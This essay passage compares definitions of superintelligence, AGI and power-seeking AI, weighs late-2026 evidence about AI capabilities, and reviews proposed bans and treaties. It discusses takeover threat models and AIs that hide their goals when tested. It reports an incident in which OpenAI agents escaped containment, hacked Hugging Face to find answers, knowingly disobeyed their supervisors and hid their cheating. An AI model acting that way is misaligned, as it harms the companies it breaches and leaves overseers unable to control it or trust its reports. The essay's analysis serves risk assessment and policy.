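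Soares also thought it did not matter whether the AI could move anything, because if people build whatever it designs, its designs are its actions. Carlsmith accepted this, since his definition already covers systems that only answer questions, but he wanted to know how the AI chose the design. He imagined a system A whose only aim is to get a high score for a single plan from a system B, which predicts whether the plan would work. If people build A's design, A affects the world, but it chose the design for its score and not as a step towards taking over.

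Soares replied that a system able to produce working plans of this sort would be at least "scary-adjacent". He also thought that anyone who could give such a powerful system one short-term goal, and no others, would already have solved the hard part of alignment.

Carlsmith was willing to call the AI's concentration "planning" as long as it supported the prediction that the AI would seek power. He thought it might not, because the AI could be as rigid as a squirrel hiding nuts. He called such competence "sphexish", after the *Sphex* wasp, which supposedly repeats the same inspection of its burrow each time someone moves its prey. Similarly, AlphaStar carries out clever plans in StarCraft that wouldn't work in other situations. Carlsmith asked whether building nanotechnology was different in kind from these tasks or just more complicated. Soares didn't expect anyone to find a sphexish way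 to build it.

The two also had different ideas of a capable system that isn't an agent. Soares guessed that Carlsmith was thinking of AIs that defer to humans. He doubted that anyone could make an AI "deferential all the way down" without understanding its internal workings far better than researchers did. Christiano had suggested assembling a capable system from weak, deferential parts, but Soares expected the result to be either incapable or not deferential. Carlsmith answered that even a perfect butler is an agent, because a butler makes plans and understands power. He had in mind systems more like image classifiers, which he considered the wrong sort of thing to worry about in this way.

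Soares's maze argument shows that a designer must attend to the consequences of its design, but not that it must understand its own position. An AI could know everything about enzymes and nothing about the company that owns its servers, and it would then have no use for power. But some tasks require knowledge of the wider world. An AI that directs a military campaign has to understand how people gain and lose power, and it will probably be able to apply that knowledge to itself. Carlsmith's rigid but competent AI is therefore easier to imagine in engineering work than in military command.

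### Drexler's alternative to agents

Carlsmith said that his picture of a future without APS systems resembled Eric Drexler's. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that AI could reach superhuman ability in every field without anyone building a superhuman agent. The ability would come from services that perform limited tasks with limited resources and time. Drexler calls the full collection "comprehensive AI services". It is comprehensive because one of the services is developing new ones.

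Drexler's main example is translation. A superhuman translator might benefit from a deep knowledge of psychology, history and chemistry, but it would use that knowledge only to turn one text into another. Acquiring money or resisting shutdown would just slow it down. Drexler supports this with Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. A highly intelligent system could therefore have the goal of translating a single page. In his view, the convergent goals on Bostrom's list belong mainly to agents whose aims are unlimited in scope and extend indefinitely into the future.

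Drexler also thinks an intelligence explosion could happen without an AI that improves itself. AI research consists of loosely connected tasks, such as designing chips, building benchmarks and searching for better network structures, and none of them requires an AI that can do everything. As developers automate more of these tasks, each improvement speeds up the others, so the improvement takes place across the whole system of tools and researchers.

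Like Carlsmith, Drexler separates the ability to learn from the ability to perform, and he thinks the usual definition of superintelligence conflates them. A brilliant engineer who could no longer form long-term memories would still be brilliant. Software companies can routinely separate the two by releasing a fixed version of a system and doing all the learning elsewhere. A superhuman system therefore needn't change after its developers have tested it.

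Drexler sees dangers in a future of AI services, which could help criminals, produce addictive products and make dangerous agents easier to build. He also expects that human organisations using these services will pursue power and resources, even though the services themselves won't. He argues that agents would be optional, because services could provide everything of value that a self-improving agent could. He thinks competition will push people to give AIs control of fast tactical decisions. He thinks strategic decisions are different because speed matters less, more is at stake and people can evaluate the advice they get.

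### Would services stay separate?

After several conversations with Drexler, Ngo replied to him in *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019). Ngo thought AI services might well replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs long before anyone built a single superhuman AGI. But he also thought that more powerful services would be harder to make safe, while weaker ones would be harder to combine into something that could compete with a unified agent.

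Ngo's example of a task that is hard to divide was writing his reply to Drexler. He had to keep an overall impression of Drexler's ideas in mind, revise it as he wrote and connect it with much else that he knew. It isn't clear which service would hold that impression, or how it would pass it to the service writing the sentences. Ngo accepted that an AGI might consist of modules, but he doubted that a system whose modules had roles chosen by humans could perform as well as one that had learned its own structure. If any useful part counts as a service, then so does each lobe of the human brain, although the whole is an agent.

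Ngo also expected companies to remove people from the process. Once a chief executive can't improve on one AI's strategy or another AI's execution of it, the company has no reason to keep one. The AIs then form one system that makes decisions and acts on them, perhaps with an open-ended goal such as maximising shareholder value. Drexler agreed that this would be dangerous and considered it more relevant than other threats.

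Even without such a goal, something has to decide which services to use for a new task. Ngo imagined an overseer that assigns work to the other services and follows complicated projects for as long as they take. It would need to plan well and understand the world, so it might be the kind of agent Drexler hoped to avoid. Ngo guessed that Drexler would want to build the overseer out of limited services too, in which case the two would disagree about how well such an overseer could compete.

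Carlsmith replies to Drexler that parts which aren't agents can together form an agent, as in his example of the automated chief executive. People could do some of the subtasks themselves as a check on the rest, though he expects slow humans to become a growing burden. He agrees with Drexler that any APS systems will exist alongside many other kinds of AI, which may help control them.

More than four years after Drexler's report, *Updating Drexler's CAIS model* endorsed many parts of it but found that it had neglected foundation models, which are large models that developers train once on very broad data and then adapt to many jobs. The report had left the impression that developers would train a new model from scratch for each task in the economy. One reader went further in a comment on the update, arguing that AI was moving towards one huge system acting as a single entity.

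Foundation models count against Drexler's picture of how people would build AI, but less clearly against his picture of how they would use it. The same model can translate a letter for one person and check a contract for another, with no shared memory or aim between the two jobs. Ngo's argument about companies is a more serious problem for Drexler, because it depends only on customers preferring an AI that finishes the whole job to one that keeps asking what to do next.

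### Aguirre's combination of three properties

In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) warns against building AI that combines high autonomy, broad generality and superhuman intelligence. He defines autonomy as independence of action, generality as breadth and adaptability, and intelligence as competence at cognitive tasks. He thinks humans are so effective because they combine all three. According to Aguirre, AI companies were already putting vast resources into systems that act for themselves in 2025, which some informally called the "year of the agent".

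AI with only some of these properties can be very useful. A chess program is highly capable but narrow, and a general assistant may need constant supervision. Aguirre wants developers to concentrate on "Tool AI", which avoids the dangerous combination of all three properties and stays under human control. He would make developers strictly liable for harm done by systems with all three, and protect developers of more limited systems from that liability.

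Aguirre's autonomy is about how much an AI does without human involvement, whereas Carlsmith's agentic planning is about how it chooses what to do. A system that only answers questions can be an APS system even though it has little autonomy. So can an AI that is excellent at hacking and useless at everything else, even though it lacks generality. Neither has the combination of properties Aguirre considers dangerous, so a law based on that combination could miss systems that Carlsmith worries about.

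The essay also defines "full" AGI as AI that can do essentially all human cognitive tasks at or above the level of top experts and can learn new ones, a standard no human meets. The definition doesn't mention autonomy, so it matches the combination only if acting independently is one of those tasks.

Aguirre writes that many of the risks would remain even if AIs reliably did what people wanted. A few companies could absorb much of the economy, or a country could go to war because it feared that a rival was about to gain a decisive advantage. AI could also spread the ability to make new weapons, and a tool that did this would need expertise but little autonomy. An AI with all three properties could replace humans, but people could also do enormous damage with one that lacked autonomy.

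### Catastrophe without a dangerous agent

Some writers describe AI risk without a dangerous agent. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* tells several stories in which AI technology leads to human extinction but "no single source of human or automated agency is the cause".

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose influence over society without a sudden jump in AI ability or an AI that seeks power. Economies, governments and cultures have served human interests partly because they needed human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers. As AIs take over these roles, institutions have less reason to care what people want. For example, a government that gets its revenue from AI companies depends less on its citizens' goodwill than one that taxes their wages.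 Losing influence in one area can also lead people to lose it in another, because those who gain economic power can use it to influence laws and public opinion.

Another possibility is that a human makes the plans and the AI supplies the ability to carry them out. Stuxnet, the computer worm that sabotaged Iranian nuclear centrifuges, needed no understanding of politics because the people who built it had that understanding. Someone with a much more capable tool might try to take over a country or the world. This could happen before anyone builds an APS system, because the AI would need only the first of Carlsmith's three properties. It might also be easier to prevent than a takeover by an APS system, because one person can direct only so many AIs, conspirators have to communicate, and governments already have laws against such plots.

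### A wider argument or a different one?

*Gradual Disempowerment* reaches the same conclusion as Carlsmith's argument, that humans permanently lose control of their future, but from different premises. It doesn't require the AIs' goals to conflict with their owners' goals, and the AIs don't have to take power because people hand it over. It therefore doesn't use instrumental convergence, and an objection to one argument may not apply to the other. For example, if Thorstad is right that the leading arguments don't establish that AIs would pursue so much power, Carlsmith's argument lacks support for a claim that *Gradual Disempowerment* doesn't rely on.

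Carlsmith focuses on AIs that seek power because AIs that don't seek it won't resist when people try to stop them. He finds it much harder to see why humans would fail to correct the problem in time in those cases. He also considers an argument that describes AIs causing a catastrophe without mentioning agency. Such an argument would still need a reason to expect that behaviour, and he thinks instrumental convergence is the best reason available.

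*Gradual Disempowerment* bases its argument on competition. A company that keeps slow, expensive human managers may lose to one that replaces them with AI, and countries face similar pressure. The AIs wouldn't resist correction, but owners who profit from them might. The argument still involves agents that plan and protect their interests, but these agents are companies and governments.

It is harder to establish that the loss of control would be permanent. If the AIs still obey someone, that person could in principle order them to give power back. Kulveit and colleagues therefore have to show that nobody who could give the order would do so, even after years of worsening conditions, whereas Carlsmith has to show that AIs will have bad enough goals. Whether anyone would give the order is mostly a question about politics and economics. We can look for evidence in how much governments still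 depend on their citizens' work and taxes, but tests of an AI's goals would provide very little.

The two routes could also combine. An AI would need much less ability to take over if people had already given it control of factories, banks and weapons. Gradual disempowerment might therefore lower the level of ability at which an AI with bad goals becomes dangerous.

### Tests of planning and situational awareness

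Experiments can separate some of the abilities that the word "agent" combines. Carlsmith describes an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AIs to play hide and seek in a simulated world with movable blocks and ramps. The hiders earned rewards only for staying out of sight, and the seekers only for seeing them. The hiders learned to block the entrances to their room, the seekers learned to get in using a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it away. In another environment, the seekers learned to "surf" on boxes, so the hiders learned to lock every box and ramp before the seekers could reach them.

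Neither team received a reward for controlling objects, but both learned to do it because it helped them win, as instrumental convergence predicts. Carlsmith isn't sure how much the AIs planned, though. Repeated training could have produced these habits in AIs with no general understanding of why resources are useful. This suggests that an AI can learn to take resources in familiar surroundings without strategic awareness, though it would probably need that awareness to do the same somewhere new.

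In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Augusto Corrêa and colleagues tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1 on problems from an international planning competition. Solving each problem means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. GPT-5 solved about as many as LAMA, a conventional planning program. All three models did worse when the researchers disguised the problems by replacing meaningful names, so some of their success depended on familiar words. The drop was smaller than in earlier studies of older models.

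These results show that language models can produce long, correct plans. For Carlsmith, however, agentic planning requires the AI to use a plan to pursue an objective, so generating one on request is not enough.

Joe Needham and colleagues studied one part of situational awareness in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They collected 1,000 prompts and transcripts from 61 datasets, some from tests and some from real use, and asked models which were which. They scored each model by the probability that it would rate a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real case. Guessing would score 0.5 and perfect judgement 1. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, and the human comparison group scored 0.92.

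Both studies used models that are at least a year old, so current models may well do better. Recognising a test is also only a small part of what Carlsmith means by strategic awareness. A strategically aware AI would also have to know what follows from being tested, such as retraining or release, and plan accordingly. An AI that could do so might behave differently when it thought nobody was testing it, which would make its behaviour in tests a poor guide to everything else on Carlsmith's list.

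## Whether today's systems qualify, and how anyone could tell

An AI can't fake a correct proof, though it might hide its goals if it recognises a test. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. Alpöge had found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), on the Lean community blog, reports that within a day dozens of people had compiled the code, two independent tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several proof checkers had accepted it.

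No human had proved the theorem in 167 years. But proving one famous theorem isn't enough to meet any definition of the dangerous system, so we also need to know what else AI can do.

### What AI can and can't do in late 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found time horizons of up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. The longest time horizon was about an hour in March 2025 and now doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

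Models are weaker at work that is hard to check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The evidence about AI research is mixed. Anthropic estimated in September 2026 that Claude had led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August. GovAI's briefing for policymakers, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, reports that the figure had been 1% five months earlier and that people gave the work only high-level supervision. The estimate should be treated with some caution because it relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

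In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, published in October, the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found, and neither succeeded.

Other evidence comes from AI behavior that nobody intended. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes how more than a thousand OpenAI agents escaped containment during a safety exercise and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. The agents acknowledged to one another that they were disobeying their supervisors' instructions, and they tried to hide their cheating.

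Here is how the AI of late 2026 compares with each definition:

| Definition | Clause | Do current systems meet it? | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's superintelligence | Greatly exceeds human performance | In some fields | Claude helped prove a conjecture that had defeated mathematicians since 1859 |
| Bostrom's superintelligence | In virtually all domains | No | Models do worse than people at some work that needs judgement |
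| Ngo's AGI | Human level on a wide range of tasks | Largely | The same models write software, prove theorems and draft contracts |
| Ngo's AGI | Including low-data tasks such as running a company | Not shown | The longest time horizon is a few working days, on tasks with checkable answers |
| Ngo's AGI | By generalising from other experience | Partly | Developers also train models directly on many kinds of work |
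| Ngo's superintelligence | Outperforms all of humanity, coordinating globally | No | Two models couldn't match a method that human researchers had already found |
| Carlsmith's APS system | Outperforms the best humans at tasks that bring power | Perhaps at some | Models are very strong at parts of research and can hack a real company |
| Carlsmith's APS system | Almost fully automates those tasks | Not research as a whole | People still led about three-quarters of Anthropic's AI research in August |
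| Carlsmith's APS system | Agentic planning | Very probably | Agents choose and revise their own steps in long tasks |
| Carlsmith's APS system | Strategic awareness | Probably, to some degree | OpenAI's agents knew that they had supervisors and tried to hide from them |
| Yudkowsky and Soares's superintelligence | Exceeds every human at almost every mental task | No | Ordinary experts still beat models at some mental tasks |
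| Karnofsky's population of AIs | Each copy can do anything a person can do from a computer | No | Designing a useful evaluation is computer work, and models failed at it |

Current systems clearly fall short of every definition of superintelligence. They are much closer to Ngo's AGI and Carlsmith's APS system, and whether they qualify as either depends on how we read particular clauses in the definitions.

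### Almost full automation

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith requires almost full automation of a task, and whether an AI achieves this depends on how finely we divide the work. Mowshowitz, in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), reports that Alpöge guided the approach until "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". Claude more or less automated the task if we define it as completing a proof once someone has found a promising approach, but not if we define it as doing mathematics, which includes choosing problems and approaches.

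Proving a theorem about prime numbers also brings little power. AI research is a better test, because a company that could automate it might soon have much more capable systems than anyone else.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR attributes most of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. If Claude did its 26% of Anthropic's research instantly while people did the other 74% at their old speed, the research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74). The two figures measure different things, but together they suggest that Claude also makes people faster at the work they still lead.

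Carlsmith's clause excludes this kind of help, however valuable it is. That makes sense in an argument about AIs taking power for themselves, since an AI that needs its human colleagues to do research has a strong reason to keep them. The exclusion makes less sense if the worry is what the company might do with such an AI.

A current system might still qualify through a narrower task such as hacking. The attack on Hugging Face shows that AIs can break into a real company without anyone telling them to, but not that they do it better than the best human hackers. People could reasonably disagree about whether APS systems already exist, depending on whether they count narrow tasks or only whole professions. They could also interpret the other clauses differently. One forecaster gave two sets of answers for two readings of "strategic awareness".

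### Running a company

Ngo chose the chief executive's job because there is so little data for training an AI to do it. A time horizon of 27 hours is about three and a half working days. A working year is about 2,000 hours, which is 74 times as long, or 6.2 doublings. If each doubling takes 3.6 months, public models would reach a time horizon of a working year in about 22 months, around September 2028.

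This wouldn't show that they could run a company. METR measured the 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and a model with that time horizon fails half the tasks of that length. It may take ten years to find out whether a company was right to enter a new market. According to Newsroom America, reinforcement learning has driven much of the progress in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to use where success is vague or slow to confirm, as in choosing a new direction for research.

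The useless evaluations are therefore more relevant to Ngo's example than the Riemann hypothesis is. Designing an evaluation means deciding what is worth measuring, and a chief executive makes many decisions of that kind. But METR's staff were judging work in their own speciality, and many human executives would probably also fail to design evaluations they found useful.

A direct test would be to put AIs in charge of several small firms for a few years, with authority to hire people, set prices and sign contracts, and compare the results with those of similar firms run by people. Even if the AIs did well, we would need to know how they had been trained before we could call them AGIs in Ngo's sense. If they had trained on thousands of simulated firms, they might have succeeded with little generalisation.

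Ngo's newer scale, which classifies AGIs by how long human experts get for each task, is easier to apply. In software, the best models may already be near or past the level of a one-day AGI. But a one-day AGI has to beat most experts at most cognitive tasks, and nobody has shown that any model does this outside fields where answers are easy to check.

### What the lack of a catastrophe shows

AI has not disempowered humanity. How much this counts against an argument depends on whether meeting its threshold is sufficient or necessary for danger.

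Suppose an AI has just crossed some threshold. Ana thinks the threshold is sufficient and that all the other conditions for a takeover hold, so she expects one within a year with 90% probability. Ben thinks the threshold is only necessary, and puts the probability at 5%. A year passes without a takeover. Ana had given this outcome a probability of 10%, and Ben had given it 95%. Someone who started out thinking that Ana and Ben were equally likely to be right should now give Ana's view a probability of

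0.10 / (0.10 + 0.95) ≈ 9.5%.

The peaceful year barely weakens Ben's view, even relative to the view that AI is harmless. Ben gave such a year a probability of 95%, and someone who thought AI posed no danger would have given it 100%.

Carlsmith is in much the same position as Ben. He offered his threshold as closer to a necessary condition for disaster than a sufficient one, and his 2021 estimates imply a risk of only about 8% (5.1/65) by 2070 if people can build APS systems. Even if we decide that such systems have existed since the summer, he would have expected the first few months to pass without disaster.

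Bostrom's threshold and the one in Yudkowsky and Soares's book are closer to sufficient conditions for catastrophe. A peaceful year with a superintelligence in existence would therefore be strong evidence against their arguments, but no superintelligence has existed yet. None of these authors claims that any AI able to plan, write code and hack would quickly seize power. The lack of a catastrophe so far would count heavily against that claim.

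The absence of a takeover attempt is also weaker evidence that no dangerous system exists if the AI has reason to wait. In Bostrom's scenario the AI prepares in secret, so the world would look normal until shortly before the takeover.

### What would count against each argument

Some observations would damage one formulation and leave the others nearly untouched:

| Formulation | What would count against it | Could people observe this before the danger arrives? |
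|---|---|---|
| Bostrom | AIs do most AI research for years but stay near human level | Yes |
| Ngo | AIs learn to do unfamiliar, long-term jobs but keep the small goals they had in training | Partly, because a large group of copies might behave differently from one AI |
| Carlsmith | Companies use many clear APS systems, and hardly any seek power in unintended ways when they could | Yes, if the early systems are too weak to take over and don't just behave well while people are watching |
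| Yudkowsky and Soares | A superintelligence built with current techniques leaves people alive | No |
| Karnofsky | AIs of human ability consistently refuse to work together against people, even when they would gain from it | Yes, in small experiments |

So far the evidence favours Bostrom on the speed of progress. METR found a marked acceleration, whereas we might expect AI's growing share of the work to bring little extra progress if AI research were about to run into serious obstacles. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, writes that a naive extrapolation would bring superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A long plateau from here would count heavily against Bostrom's argument, and we would see it without building anything more dangerous.

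The attack on Hugging Face bears on Carlsmith's and Karnofsky's arguments. AIs gained access that nobody meant them to have because it helped with a task, and many AIs together hid something from people. But the agents were pursuing a very small goal, getting answers to an assignment, and the incident caused far less than a trillion dollars of damage. It also involved only one company's agents, so it doesn't show whether rival companies' AIs would cooperate.

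Yudkowsky and Soares's claim is much harder to test directly. *The Problem* (2024), from their institute, MIRI, gives a version with a date and what seems to be a lower threshold. It predicts "an unprecedented catastrophe" if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade. If someone builds such an AI before 2030 and all goes well, the prediction will have failed, but the only way to find out is to build it. Until then, researchers can only check the reasons behind the prediction. For example, they could try to give an AI a particular goal, use an independent method to find out what it learned, and see whether the results get better or worse as models become more capable.

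### Attempts to measure the threshold

If experts can't agree whether a system meets a definition, they can't use that definition to decide when to stop. Several researchers have therefore tried to make AGI measurable.

Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind proposed a scale with five levels above "no AI" in *Levels of AGI* (2023). An "emerging" system is as good as an unskilled person or somewhat better, and a "competent" one is at least as good as the median skilled adult. "Expert" and "virtuoso" systems reach the 90th and 99th percentiles, and a "superhuman" one outperforms everyone. The paper rates systems either on a narrow task or on general ability, which means performing at a given level on most cognitive tasks. It rated AlphaGo as a narrow virtuoso and the ChatGPT of 2023 as an emerging AGI. It rates autonomy on a separate scale, because people can use a very capable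 system just as a tool.

*A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, scores AI against a well-educated adult in ten areas that psychologists use to describe human intelligence, including knowledge, reasoning, memory and speed. Each area counts for 10% of the total. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 a little under 60%, and both got zero for storing long-term memories. An AI with perfect scores in the other nine areas would get 90% even if it couldn't store any long-term memories.

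Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He would first test it on a wide range of these tasks, then have a team of people look for any it can't do. A single clear failure would count against the AI, even if its average score were high. According to Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026), Legg thinks such an AI will more likely than not arrive before 2028.

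Demis Hassabis, another of DeepMind's founders, has a much more demanding standard, which requires a system to have the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he proposes training an AI only on what people knew in 1911 and seeing whether it can derive general relativity, which Einstein completed in 1915. The cut-off date keeps the AI from repeating an answer it has read. But this would be an odd way to assess a commercial model, because developers would have to train a different model on far less text.

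None of these measures was designed to show when AI becomes dangerous, and they could easily miss an APS system. For example, an AI might be the world's best hacker, plan well and understand power, but be unable to remember yesterday or follow a film. It would get a mediocre score on Hendrycks and colleagues' test, Legg's team would quickly find a task it failed, and it would not be able to derive general relativity. Carlsmith's definition depends on what an AI does best, so a test for it has to measure hacking, persuasion and strategy separately. A very high score on a broad test would be more relevant to Bostrom's definition, which allows few weaknesses.

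Another approach is to measure an effect of AI instead of its abilities. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra explains, the company meets this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and if automating research could plausibly be the cause. This is far more precise than "superintelligence", yet people still disagreed about when Anthropic crossed the threshold. In early November 2026 the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" it. Cotra read METR's report and concluded that Anthropic already had. On 10 November Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold, but based this on what it expected from future models.

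### Who can see the evidence

Cotra had to rely on the public version of METR's report. METR had seen internal data, but Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the information could speed up other developers' work. This may well be a good reason, since faster AI progress could bring the danger closer, but the redactions leave outsiders unable to check the conclusion.

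More access wouldn't have settled everything, because much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine it. Companies also have stronger models than the ones they release, so the first people able to notice that a system has crossed a threshold will probably work for the company that built it, and they will have money and reputation at stake.

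### Superintelligence in political texts

Politicians now also use the word "superintelligence", and not always with the same meaning. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump wants to use the word for AI in general, because "artificial" makes AI "sound fake".

The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, published in October 2025, defines superintelligence much as Bostrom does, as AI that could significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. A March 2026 draft bill from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders (2026) would pause the construction of AI data centres, and it quotes the statement's call for "a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would last until there was both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that development would be safe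 and controllable.

U.S. Senator Josh Hawley's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* sets a lower threshold for ability but adds other conditions. According to Legisletter's summary of the bill, *S. 2938*, an artificial superintelligence can work autonomously for long periods in open-ended environments, match or exceed humans in most domains, and potentially modify itself to escape human control. The bill would have the government assess such systems. A vague definition does limited harm in that case, because officials can study a borderline system without first deciding whether anyone has committed a crime.

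A law proposed by Sanders and Casar would make it necessary to decide whether an AI system counts as superintelligence. Their summary of the proposal, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines the term in two ways. An AI qualifies if it can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of domains or tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also qualifies if it could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years.

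Matching humans across a broad range of tasks is roughly Ngo's standard for AGI, without his requirement that the system generalise. This standard is far below what Bostrom or Yudkowsky and Soares mean by superintelligence. The summary doesn't specify which humans the AI has to match. If it means ordinary adults, one could make a good case that the leading models of 2026 already qualify.

The other half of the definition is close to the one Harms used when he defended Yudkowsky and Soares's book. He defined the dangerous system as an AI capable of taking over the world. This identifies the right danger, but nobody can directly prove that an AI has this ability unless the AI uses it, so a court would have to rely on expert opinion about what the AI might do.

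The full bill would also make it illegal to develop, possess, fund or deploy AI with any "superintelligence precursor characteristic". Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) reports that the bill uses this term for any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence, and lists six. One is the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Others, according to Roll Call, include helping to design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, deceiving humans, and modifying its own functions.

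Reason objects that the bill would outlaw the AI that leading companies already make, which seems right given the bill's wording. The sponsors' press release claimed that today's models "can automate research to build smarter AI" and can get round restrictions to hack into computers. Both abilities are on the bill's list of traits. Casar has said that the bill wouldn't pause all AI and that he looks forward to medical breakthroughs, but a model that could make those breakthroughs might well have one of the listed traits. Deception is an especially poor marker, since quite weak models can deceive people.

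### Why a ban needs a threshold people can recognise beforehand

A ban on AI that can overpower humanity would not help developers tell in advance whether a system is covered, and regulators could prove a violation only after a catastrophe that they might not survive. A law that merely prohibited buildings that will collapse would have the same defect. Building codes instead specify how much weight a floor must hold, which an engineer can calculate before anyone moves in.

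The problem is worse for AI because developers usually find out what a model can do by testing it after training. Under the Sanders and Casar bill, a company could therefore break the law before it knew it had. Reason notes that the criminal penalties cover reckless as well as intentional violations, so a company would have to judge in advance how capable its next model might be.

The precursor traits are an attempt to solve this. If AI research by AI is likely to lead to superintelligence, the government can step in when it sees that trait, before superintelligence exists. Carlsmith made the same choice when he set his threshold low. In both cases, many systems above the threshold will be harmless, and a criminal law with such a threshold can send people to prison for building something safe.

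Limits on computing power are easier to enforce. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes a treaty that would restrict how much computation developers use in training, with inspectors tracking the chips. A company knows this amount before training begins. According to the proposal, verification could leak sensitive information, and the treaty would be costly for industry and financial markets. Computation is only a rough guide to ability. As training methods improve, developers can get a more capable model from the same amount of computation, so a fixed limit would allow increasingly dangerous systems each year. The treaty would therefore also restrict some research.

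A limit can also go out of date if it refers to a particular model. In 2023 an open letter, which Sanders's draft bill also quotes, asked laboratories to pause the training of systems "more powerful than GPT-4". At the time readers knew roughly which systems that meant. By late 2026 the same wording would cover all the leading models, including many that people have used for years without disaster.

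Anthropic's threshold includes expected progress as well as observed progress, so the company could declare the threshold met before it had a model that clearly showed the acceleration. This gives it more time to act. Lawmakers could adopt the same approach, but regulators would then need to see companies' internal forecasts, and a company that wanted to keep training would have a reason to make those forecasts low.
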